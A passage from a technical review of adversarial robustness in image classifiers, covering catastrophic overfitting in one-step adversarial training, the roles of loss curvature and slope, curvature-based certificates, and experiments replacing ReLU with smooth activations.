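ELLE, a penalty on local nonlinearity that takes less compute, has a standard deviation of 25.3 points in robust accuracy across the three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Under 50-step PGD, the same networks averaged 47.2% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples in the failed run. Gradient masking can still occur with a linearity penalty if training evaluates the penalty at too few points.

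Other experiments suggest that alignment may not be needed. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that, in a simple network, high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtained better results in half the training time by aligning logits instead of gradients, and then found that adding noise to the images could replace the alignment step.

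### Work on one-step training since 2024

Teymourian and colleagues adapt the length of the attack step to the curvature of the loss. Let s be the sign of the gradient g, and let g′ be the gradient after a step of length α along s. The slope along s changes from ‖g‖₁ to s·g′. If it keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at

α / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁).

For example, if the slope halves over a step of 8/255, the best step is 16/255. If the slope does not fall, the method uses the longest step allowed. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In practice, SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02, uses a running average over earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the estimated optimum.

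On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step for almost all of training, which suggests that the loss stayed nearly linear. Adjusting the step mattered more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. There SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier methods that prevent collapse on CIFAR-10 scored 1.9% each. Without the curvature-based step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

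The cosine between g and g′ also gives a short warning before the FGSM and PGD accuracies separate. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the gap became visible.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looks for the cause of the overfitting in the weights. Pan saved an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept their robustness of 44% to 46% throughout.

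Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this path, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back. To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever validation robustness falls by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset collapsed, and their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. Without the reset, two of the four runs collapsed. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

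The underlying training method penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. An affine network has no curvature but would still incur this penalty if its slope were steep, so Pan's method, like CURE, does not act on curvature alone.

Pan's measurements also show that weak attacks can fail to detect the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. In another run, robustness collapsed on the test set, but even ten-step PGD on the validation images did not reveal it.

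Researchers do not yet agree on the mechanism behind the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. On this account, the network overfits to the training perturbation, which acts as the trigger.

### Separating curvature from slope

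The clearest evidence on the causal claim comes from networks with low curvature but ordinary slopes. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define normalised curvature as

‖∇²ℓ(x)‖ / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, with a small constant added to the denominator. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this ratio essentially unchanged.

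One method trains low-curvature networks that use a version of softplus with trainable sharpness and limit how much each layer can magnify its input. Training penalises both the sharpness and the magnification in batch normalisation, which together bound the normalised curvature. This needs no extra gradient computation for each image. An epoch takes 1.6 times as long as in ordinary training, compared with about five times for CURE. The baseline network uses a very sharp softplus that approximates ReLU but has second derivatives everywhere.

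The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. "Slope penalty" means a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, and the last two columns give accuracy under PGD with l2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2:

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
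| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalised curvature to about a quarter raised robust accuracy by only about two points, whereas the slope penalty raised it by more than 20 points. CURE gave the same gradient length as the slope penalty and almost the same robustness, even though its normalised curvature was higher. In this experiment, CURE's effect on the slope is enough to explain its success.

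Curvature still seems to matter once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty improved robust accuracy even though the gradient norm increased slightly. The improvement grew with the perturbation budget, from 0.8 points at 0.05 to 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2, as one would expect if the loss's curvature matters more over longer distances. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so these experiments may understate the effect of curvature for larger perturbations.

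The low-curvature networks also show that curvature at a point may be a poor guide to how the loss behaves nearby. Srinivas and colleagues derive an approximate upper bound of r‖∇ℓ‖(1 + ½rC) on the change in loss from a perturbation of length r, where C is the normalised curvature. At r = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 14.5 for the ordinary network and 4.5 for the low-curvature one, yet their robust accuracies differ by only two percentage points. A very sharp softplus has large second derivatives only near its bend, so the high curvature does not persist over the whole step.

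Normalising by the gradient does not completely remove the slope either. For a two-class network with an affine margin, the normalised curvature is

p(1 − p)‖∇F‖² / ((1 − p)‖∇F‖) = p‖∇F‖.

For a confident correct prediction, this is almost exactly the slope of the margin. Srinivas and colleagues were surprised that the slope penalty also lowered normalised curvature, and suggested the softmax term of the loss Hessian as a partial explanation. The formula supports that explanation. It may also explain why they found that gradient length and Hessian size were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was nearly the same. The factor 1 − p, which depends strongly on confidence, cancels when Hessian size is divided by gradient length.

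The ranking stayed the same under a stronger attack, AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, except that CURE fell just behind the slope penalty. Accuracy under this attack was 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.7% for the low-curvature network, 50.1% for CURE, 50.3% for the slope penalty, 52.5% for low curvature combined with the slope penalty, and 55.2% for adversarial training. CURE combined with an explicit slope penalty did better, at 60.8%, but its clean accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 75.5% for adversarial training and 76.7% for the ordinary network.

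## What changes when the activation is smooth

With smooth activations, the loss Hessian includes the term Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ, which vanishes in a ReLU network. Srinivas and colleagues built their low-curvature networks with softplus, which gives the logits ordinary second derivatives that training can reduce.

### The Hessian of the logits

For a network with one hidden layer, write the margin function as

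F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(uⱼ) + c, with uⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ.

Here σ is the activation, wⱼ holds the weights into unit j, and aⱼ is the difference between the unit's output weights for the two classes. The gradient is Σⱼ aⱼσ′(uⱼ)wⱼ. Differentiating again gives

∇²F = Σⱼ aⱼσ″(uⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Each unit bends F only along its own weight vector, upwards if aⱼσ″(uⱼ) is positive and downwards if it is negative. With ReLU, σ″ is zero on both sides of the kink, so the sum is zero. Unlike the softmax term of the loss Hessian, the sum for a smooth activation can have negative eigenvalues and a rank greater than the number of classes.

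In a deeper network every hidden unit contributes a term of the same kind. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive a formula that is equivalent to

∇²F = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ) σ″(uⱼ) ∇uⱼ∇uⱼᵀ,

where j runs over the units of all hidden layers and hⱼ = σ(uⱼ) is a unit's output. The gradient ∇uⱼ describes how the input image affects the unit through the earlier layers, and ∂F/∂hⱼ describes how the unit affects the margin through the later ones.

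The second derivative contains the squared slopes of earlier layers, so curvature can grow faster with depth than slope does. Consider a chain with one unit per layer, where every weight is 2 and the activation's slope is at most 1. With one hidden unit, the slope of F is at most 4 and its second derivative is at most 8 times the peak of σ″. With three hidden units, the slope is at most 16 and the second derivative is at most 32 + 64 + 128 = 224 times that peak. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound with this structure for whole weight matrices, which is why they recommend weight decay to lower curvature.

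### How sharply common activations bend

The largest second derivatives of four smooth activations are:

| Activation | Formula | Peak of σ″ |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus with sharpness β | log(1 + exp(βu)) / β | β/4 |
| SiLU (also called Swish) | u · sigmoid(u) | 0.5 |
| GELU | u · Φ(u) | about 0.80 |
| ELU | u for u ≥ 0, exp(u) − 1 for u < 0 | 1 |

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The second derivative of GELU is (2 − u²) times the standard normal density, which peaks at 2/√(2π) when u = 0. ELU's second derivative approaches its peak as u rises to zero from below, but never reaches it. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) gives the value for softplus and the general result for Swish, u · sigmoid(βu), whose maximum is β/2. SiLU is Swish with β = 1.

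*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) reports the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with different smooth activations. This eigenvalue was larger for activations with a higher maximum second derivative.

However, a network's curvature also depends on its weights, which can offset a low peak in σ″. Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged, but it turns a softplus unit with β = 1 into one with β = 100, whose peak is a hundred times higher. Training can therefore make an activation with a low peak behave like one with a high peak.

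Like ReLU, all four activations have a slope that goes from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. The integral of σ″ over all inputs is therefore 1 for each of them, the same as the weight of the Dirac delta in ReLU's second derivative.

### From softplus to ReLU

The slope of softplus is sigmoid(βu), so its second derivative is β · sigmoid(βu) · (1 − sigmoid(βu)). As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the two never differ by more than log 2 / β. As β falls to zero, softplus minus the constant log 2 / β approaches the line u/2. Srinivas and colleagues subtract this constant so that training can move a layer anywhere between nearly linear and nearly ReLU.

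The table below shows how curvature changes as softplus approaches ReLU in the two-input example, F(x₁, x₂) = max{0, x₁} + 3·max{0, x₂} − 1. It gives the second derivative of F along x₂ with softplus in place of both ReLU units. The fourth column is the finite-scale estimate for a step from x₂ = −0.1 to x₂ = 0.1, and the last is the width of the interval in which the slope climbs from 10% to 90% of its final value.

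| Sharpness β | Second derivative at x₂ = −0.1 | At x₂ = 0 | Estimate over a step of 0.2 | Width of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 75 | 15.0 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 750 | 15.0 | 0.0044 |
| ReLU | 0 | undefined | 15 | 0 |

Raising β from 10 to 100 almost eliminates the curvature at x₂ = −0.1 and multiplies it by ten where the ReLU network has its kink. The integral of the curvature along x₂ stays at 3, the size of the ReLU network's jump in slope. A sharper activation therefore concentrates the same total curvature in a thinner layer. The finite-scale estimate hardly changes once the bend is much narrower than the step.

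Formal smoothness is therefore a poor guide to the gradients an attack encounters. At (0.2, −0.1), the slope of F along x₂ is 0.81 for β = 10 but only 0.00014 for β = 100. The gradient for β = 10 points clearly towards the nearby boundary that the ReLU gradient misses, but the gradient for β = 100 is almost as misleading as ReLU's. The linear distance formula gives 0.58 for β = 10 and 0.80 for β = 100, compared with true distances of 0.34 and 0.35.

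### Certificates from a curvature bound

A bound on the second derivatives at every input turns the earlier quadratic bound into a guarantee. Suppose no eigenvalue of ∇²F exceeds M in absolute value anywhere, and let g be the gradient of F at x. The distance from x to the boundary is then at least

(√(‖g‖² + 2M·F(x)) − ‖g‖) / M.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derive this certified radius in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* and compare it with the simpler certificate F(x)/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep F can be anywhere. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such certificates, notes that computing one takes a single forward pass once L is known. The review adds that ordinary training leaves L unknown, so the method needs networks designed to have a known constant.

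Slope certificates work for ReLU, but curvature certificates depend on how sharp the activation is. In the two-input example at (0.2, −0.1), with the margin −F, the largest possible slope is √10 and M is 3β/4:

| Sharpness β | Certified from curvature | Certified from slope | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
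| ReLU | none | 0.25 | 0.35 |

For large M the certified radius is about √(2F(x)/M), so it shrinks to zero as softplus approaches ReLU, even though the true distance barely changes. This happens because M must bound the curvature at the sharpest bend in the network, and the certificate allows F to bend that sharply along the whole path. The bend is actually confined to a thin layer and can change the slope by at most 3. A bound on the total change in the gradient, like the one that gave 0.19 for this example earlier, stays finite for ReLU.

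Singla and Feizi obtain a tighter certificate than the closed formula by solving an optimisation problem. They minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηF(x′)

over all inputs x′. The first term curves upwards by 1 in every direction. If M times η is at most 1, it outweighs any downward bend of ηF, so the sum is convex and its minimum is easy to find. The minimum is never larger than half the squared distance to the boundary, because F is zero there. They then choose the η that gives the largest value. If the minimising x′ lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest boundary point.

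The method returns the exact distance to the decision boundary, ‖r‖, when M‖r‖ is no larger than the length of the gradient at the nearest boundary point. In the example with β = 10, M‖r‖ is 2.5 and the gradient has length 2.9, so the result is exact. With β = 100, M‖r‖ is 26 and the gradient has length 3.2, so the certified distance is smaller than the true one.

### Certified accuracy in practice

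To obtain M for one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi replace each σ″(uⱼ) with its largest or smallest possible value and compute the extreme eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. For deeper networks they multiply norms of weight matrices, which gives a much looser bound. Adding the bound to the training loss as a penalty helps greatly. For sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST, the average certified l2 distances were:

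| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 0.284 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 0.246 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 1.053 | 0.195 | 0.406 |

CROWN is a bound-propagation method that uses slopes instead of curvature. With the penalty, the curvature certificate is more than twice as large as CROWN's at every depth, and clean accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The certificate is smaller than CROWN's for networks with two or more hidden layers if the penalty is not used.

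A stronger penalty made many certificates exact. Singla and Feizi found the provably nearest boundary point for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST images in networks with one, two and three hidden layers. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%, about as low as those found using the linear regions of ordinary ReLU networks. By default, they computed certificates only for the boundary with the second most likely class, so the boundary with a third class could in principle be closer.

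Softplus networks trained with the curvature penalty, on perturbations found by a similar optimisation, had higher certified accuracy than ReLU networks trained with two competing methods. At an l2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the softplus networks reached 69.79% with one hidden layer, 57.78% with two and 53.19% with three. The best ReLU networks reached 44.96%, 44.74% and 44.66% at the same depths. Softplus alone does not explain the advantage, since softplus networks trained with one of the competing methods, CROWN-IBP, reached only 41% to 42%.

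Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks and CIFAR-10. They define curvature as the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the largest value of ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of inputs. This definition covers ELU despite the jump in its second derivative, but not ReLU, because its gradient jumps.

They build the bound layer by layer. If an earlier part of the network has slope at most L₁ and curvature at most C₁, and a later part has L₂ and C₂, then the curvature of the combination in the l2 norm is at most

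L₂C₁ + C₂L₁².

If every layer has slope at most 1, the bound reduces to the sum of the layers' curvatures and no longer multiplies with depth. Fixing one of the two points at the image also tightens the bound, since only changes relative to that image matter.

With the bound as a training penalty, the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at three l2 radii were:

| Network and training | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
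|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, margin-based (CRM) | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected, margin-based (CRM) | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| Slope at most 1 by design (SLL) | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

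CRM uses slope certificates and trains the network to enlarge them. The curvature penalty raised certified accuracy at every radius, although it lowered the SLL network's clean accuracy by four points. All these networks are far less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-18.

The certificates can still be close to the true robust accuracy. For one fully connected network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images at a radius of 0.14, and 48.46% were still classified correctly after a PGD attack, so the true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The curvature bound can also prove that an attack exists without running one, because it limits how much F can bend away from zero along the gradient. This method alone showed that robust accuracy was at most 49.74%, a looser upper bound than PGD's.

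Quadratic functions can still help with ReLU if they do not have to match its second derivatives. For example, the parabola (u + 1)²/4 is never below max{0, u} and touches it at u = −1 and u = 1. Singla and Feizi certify ReLU networks with one hidden layer by constructing a quadratic function that never exceeds the margin, and they obtain better certificates than with a version of CROWN.

### Softplus and the stability of explanations

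Researchers also use softplus to stabilise explanations of a network's predictions. A common explanation is a saliency map, the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the pixels. A small change to an image can alter this map completely while leaving the scores almost unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues bound the change in the map by the length of the path between the two images times the largest Hessian norm, so lower curvature guarantees a more stable map.

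Earlier work replaced ReLU with softplus only when computing the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues instead trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with softplus, and also tried weight decay and a penalty on the input Hessian. They added Gaussian noise to test images and measured how strongly the saliency maps correlated with those of the original images. Each method made the maps more stable, and combining all three worked best.

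More stable gradients did not make the network noticeably more robust. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with softplus and weight decay, which reduced the average norm of the loss Hessian to 1,053, from 6,062 in their near-ReLU baseline. The gradient norm barely changed, from 19.7 to 18.1, and neither did accuracy under PGD with an l2 budget of 0.1, which went from 37.6% to 38.0%. Their own low-curvature networks showed the same pattern.

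### Architectures that are not piecewise linear

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models and a common one for images, contain several components that are not piecewise linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, lists them for three families of open models. Gemma 3 uses GELU, Qwen 3 uses Swish, and Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, a gated activation that multiplies the Swish of one linear function of the input by another linear function. All three also use softmax attention and a normalisation layer.

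Gating changes the curvature more than smoothing a kink does. If both linear functions in SwiGLU equal u, its output is u² · sigmoid(u), which is close to u² for large positive u. As u grows, the second derivative approaches 2 rather than 0, and the slope increases without limit. Replacing Swish with ReLU inside the gate would not make the network piecewise linear, because the product of two linear functions is quadratic.

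Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, and its variant RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries. Unlike batch normalisation, both recompute the divisor for every input at test time. Doubling the input of RMSNorm leaves its output essentially unchanged, so RMSNorm is not linear.

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. A softmax produces the weights from scores, which are products of linear functions of the token vectors. Its derivative is diag(a) − aaᵀ, where a is the vector of weights. This matrix, which has the same form as one in the loss Hessian, has norm at most ½ and vanishes only when all the weight falls on one token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured how evenly the heads of a working language model spread their attention, on a scale from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread.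 The values ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, so the softmax was a source of nonlinearity throughout.

The slope of self-attention has no upper limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, because the attention scores contain products of inputs. Self-attention therefore has no global curvature bound like those used for softplus networks, and a certificate would need a bound that holds only within a limited range of inputs.

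The linearity in the title of Golden's paper is different from the linearity of a ReLU network within a region. Golden freezes the nonlinear factors at their values for a given input, which turns the whole model into a matrix that reproduces its output at that input with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. For SiLU at u = 2, freezing the sigmoid gives the linear function 0.88u, which has the correct value, 1.76, but a slope of 0.88 instead of the true 1.09. The frozen function is therefore wrong as soon as u changes. Golden notes that the matrix is valid only at the one input, not in a region around it.

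### Recent measurements

Paiton and colleagues' boundary measurements from November 2026 cover smooth networks, but only convolutional ones with ELU. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the Jacobians of individual language-model layers across related prompts, such as several about dogs. A few directions dominated each Jacobian, and the singular values followed similar profiles across prompts. This supports using a linear model of a layer to steer its activations. However, the comparison is across prompts and each Jacobian is taken with respect to the layer's own inputs, so the results don't measure the curvature of the whole model around one input.

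*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input in image-generating models. During training, the curvature on validation images separates from that on training images when the model begins to memorise its training set. The measure could not show how often the model copied a particular image, and the experiments did not test adversarial robustness.

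Much of the other recent work on curvature in transformers concerns the weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the Hessian of a transformer block with respect to its parameters and finds that the largest entries are those for the value matrix, which produces the vectors that attention averages. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes estimates of such Hessians for models with 10 to 70 billion parameters. Neither result can substitute for a measurement of input curvature.

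## Experiments that replace ReLU with smooth activations

Since 2020, several groups have changed the activation function in adversarially trained image networks while keeping the architecture, data and training attack the same. They disagree about which activations help and why.

### ReLU's effect on training gradients

Adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the image to build the attack and the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLU degrades both gradients because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero.

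To test this, they kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, and used the slope of softplus with sharpness β = 10 in the backward pass, which computes gradients. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step PGD and a budget of 4/255, and tested it with 200-step PGD at the same budget:

| Softplus slope used for | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
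| Neither gradient | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| The weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use ReLU at test time, so their logits have zero pointwise curvature, and a difference in second derivatives cannot explain the extra 3.9 points. Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%, so about two-thirds of softplus's total gain came without changing the finished network's activation.

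More computation did not match the gain from the better gradients. Adding a second attack step during training raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, while doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

Other smooth activations did better still. SiLU reached 42.3% accuracy under attack and 69.7% on clean images, while a ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4% under attack. Xie and colleagues also designed SmoothReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and x − log(αx + 1)/α for positive ones. It reached 40.3% under attack, so the gain does not require nonzero outputs for negative inputs. Its second derivative just above zero equals α, which is trainable and starts at 400, so training begins with a function very close to ReLU.

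A variant of ELU tests the effect of the kink more directly. Multiplying ELU's negative part by 2 makes its slope drop from 2 to 1 at zero, a jump as large as ReLU's. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%, close to ReLU's. CELU, which stretches the negative part so that the slope stays continuous, lost only 0.5 points at the corresponding setting. This suggests that the kink reduces robustness, though the altered ELU also has steeper slopes on part of its range.

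The pattern only partly held on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 trained using the one-step method and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, GELU gained 0.7 points over ReLU and softplus gained 2.3, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. Their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 percentage points higher than ReLU's, so these networks had trouble fitting the training images.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

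During long adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images can keep rising after accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall, which is called robust overfitting. In their 2021 study of low-curvature activations, Singla and colleagues found that this overfitting depends strongly on the activation function.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD, and tested it with 20-step PGD and five restarts, at 8/255. One experiment varied the sharpness β of Swish. The accuracies on attacked images at the end of training were:

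| Sharpness β | Peak second derivative | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 |

Lower curvature closes the gap between training and test accuracy because training accuracy falls faster than test accuracy. Singla and colleagues motivate the study by arguing, from the curvature bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, that lower activation curvature should give more robustness if everything else stays fixed. In this table other factors also change, and the network with the highest curvature is the most robust.

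Low curvature clearly improves robustness when training runs without early stopping. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished with 24.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.8% for ReLU. Choosing the best checkpoint on validation images removes the difference, with 25.8% for SiLU and 25.9% for ReLU. On CIFAR-10, the same selection method gives ReLU the higher accuracy, 51.1% compared with 49.4% for SiLU.

The benefit also shrinks as networks get larger. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but the widest ReLU networks did as well as the best SiLU network.

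This effect does not require smoothness. Leaky ReLU has slope k for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so it has a kink unless k = 1. The gap was 4.0 points with k = 0.5 and 33.0 points with k = 0, which is ReLU. Test accuracy was 48.7% and 49.5%, respectively. The peak second derivative is infinite in both cases, but the jump in slope, 1 − k, is half as large for k = 0.5. The results for LiSHT, the function u · tanh(u), also suggest that the size of the change in slope matters. Its slope runs from −1 to 1, a total change of 2, and it had the largest gap, 45.1 points, although its peak second derivative is only 2. Overfitting therefore seems to depend on the total change in an activation's slope as well as on how abruptly the slope changes.

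### Letting training choose the sharpness

In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) made the sharpness a trainable parameter shared by all units in the network. They also introduced PSSiLU, a Swish with a second trainable parameter that changes its response to negative inputs.

The published version of 2022 contains the more useful comparison. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, with and without six million extra images from a generative model. The accuracies under AutoAttack at about 8/255 were:

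| Activation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, extra images | WideResNet | WideResNet, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.46% | 53.67% | 51.95% | 59.27% |
| SiLU | 47.41% | 54.07% | 48.39% | 55.10% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 44.64% | 49.41% | 44.41% | 49.14% |
| Swish, trained β | 49.64% | 55.20% | 51.92% | 60.37% |
| Softplus, trained β | 49.28% | 56.78% | 52.74% | 60.94% |
| PSSiLU | 49.27% | 58.21% | 51.47% | 61.96% |

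Standard softplus does worst in every column, but softplus with a trained sharpness beats ReLU in all of them. Without extra images, training raised softplus's β to 27 for ResNet-18 and 40 for the WideResNet, giving peak second derivatives of 6.8 and 9.9, compared with 4.7 and 5.5 for Swish. Training adjusts the sharpness to lower the training loss, so the resulting value is not necessarily the most robust one. When Dai and colleagues fixed the sharpness by hand, a β of about 5 worked best, half the value that training found for Swish.

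The gains without extra images are small, and they changed between versions. In the preprint, ReLU scored 44.58% on ResNet-18, almost four points less than in the published table, and SiLU scored higher than ReLU. One possible reason for the change is that the later networks had overfitted less, since overfitting hurts ReLU more than SiLU. The published text still reports a gain of 2.28 points for PSSiLU on the WideResNet without extra images, which matches the preprint's table, but in the published table PSSiLU is 0.48 points behind ReLU.

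After adversarial training and under AutoAttack, networks were most robust when the activation function's outputs for negative inputs were near zero, as in ReLU. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues had earlier found that positive outputs for negative inputs helped, but they had tested ordinarily trained networks against weak attacks.

### An optimum between SiLU and ReLU

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues made the most detailed scan of sharpness. They tried 50 sharpness values each for softplus, Swish and a third family, u times the derivative of Swish. They trained networks with TRADES, with DAJAT, which adds data augmentation, and with DKL, which changes the loss that compares clean and attacked predictions. They tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255.

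For ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10, plotting robust accuracy against β gave a different curve for each of the three activation families, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the peak second derivative, up to a value of 15. Robust accuracy rose until the peak second derivative reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. For Swish, the same range was also best with TRADES and DKL, on CIFAR-100, and with a WideResNet-28-10 trained by TRADES.

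The study also compares tuned activations with standard ones, again with ResNet-18 and DAJAT on CIFAR-10:

| Activation | Peak second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | at least 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, β = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, β = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
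| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

Yu and colleagues list a peak second derivative of 0.362 for Mish, which is u · tanh(log(1 + exp(u))). This is too low, because the second derivative is already 0.64 at u = 0. With the correction, robustness increases with peak curvature across SiLU, Mish and GELU. ELU is an exception, since it has a higher peak than GELU but is 8.6 points less robust. The peak is a good summary only when the activations being compared have similar shapes.

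Each setting was trained only once. The winning activations were chosen from many settings, while ReLU and GELU had one run each, so the three-point lead is probably a little too large. The evidence that an optimum exists is stronger, because dozens of runs at neighbouring settings follow the same curve. *RCR-AF* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers and Kafeng Wang, reported 51.96% under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 with another tunable activation, after trying settings from 5 to 50.

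### Is lower curvature better or worse?

On CIFAR-10, the measurements are consistent with both the claim that low curvature reduces overfitting and the later claim that the best peak is between 4 and 10, even though low-curvature activations such as SiLU and GELU have peaks below 1. Lower curvature shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy, while the 4 to 10 range is meant to maximize test accuracy itself. In the experiments of Singla and colleagues, the best Swish had a peak of 5, which is inside that range, and with early stopping it beat ReLU by 0.33 points. The sharpness values that training selected for Dai and colleagues also lie inside the range.

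The ImageNet results are an exception. SiLU, with a peak second derivative of 0.5, reached 42.3% robust accuracy, ELU with a peak of 1 reached 41.1%, and softplus with a peak of 2.5 came last among the smooth activations at 38.7%. Xie and colleagues used one-step training, a smaller perturbation budget and a different network, any of which could move the optimum. The 2026 scan did not include ImageNet, so it supports the range from 4 to 10 only for small images.

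### A mechanism in the weights

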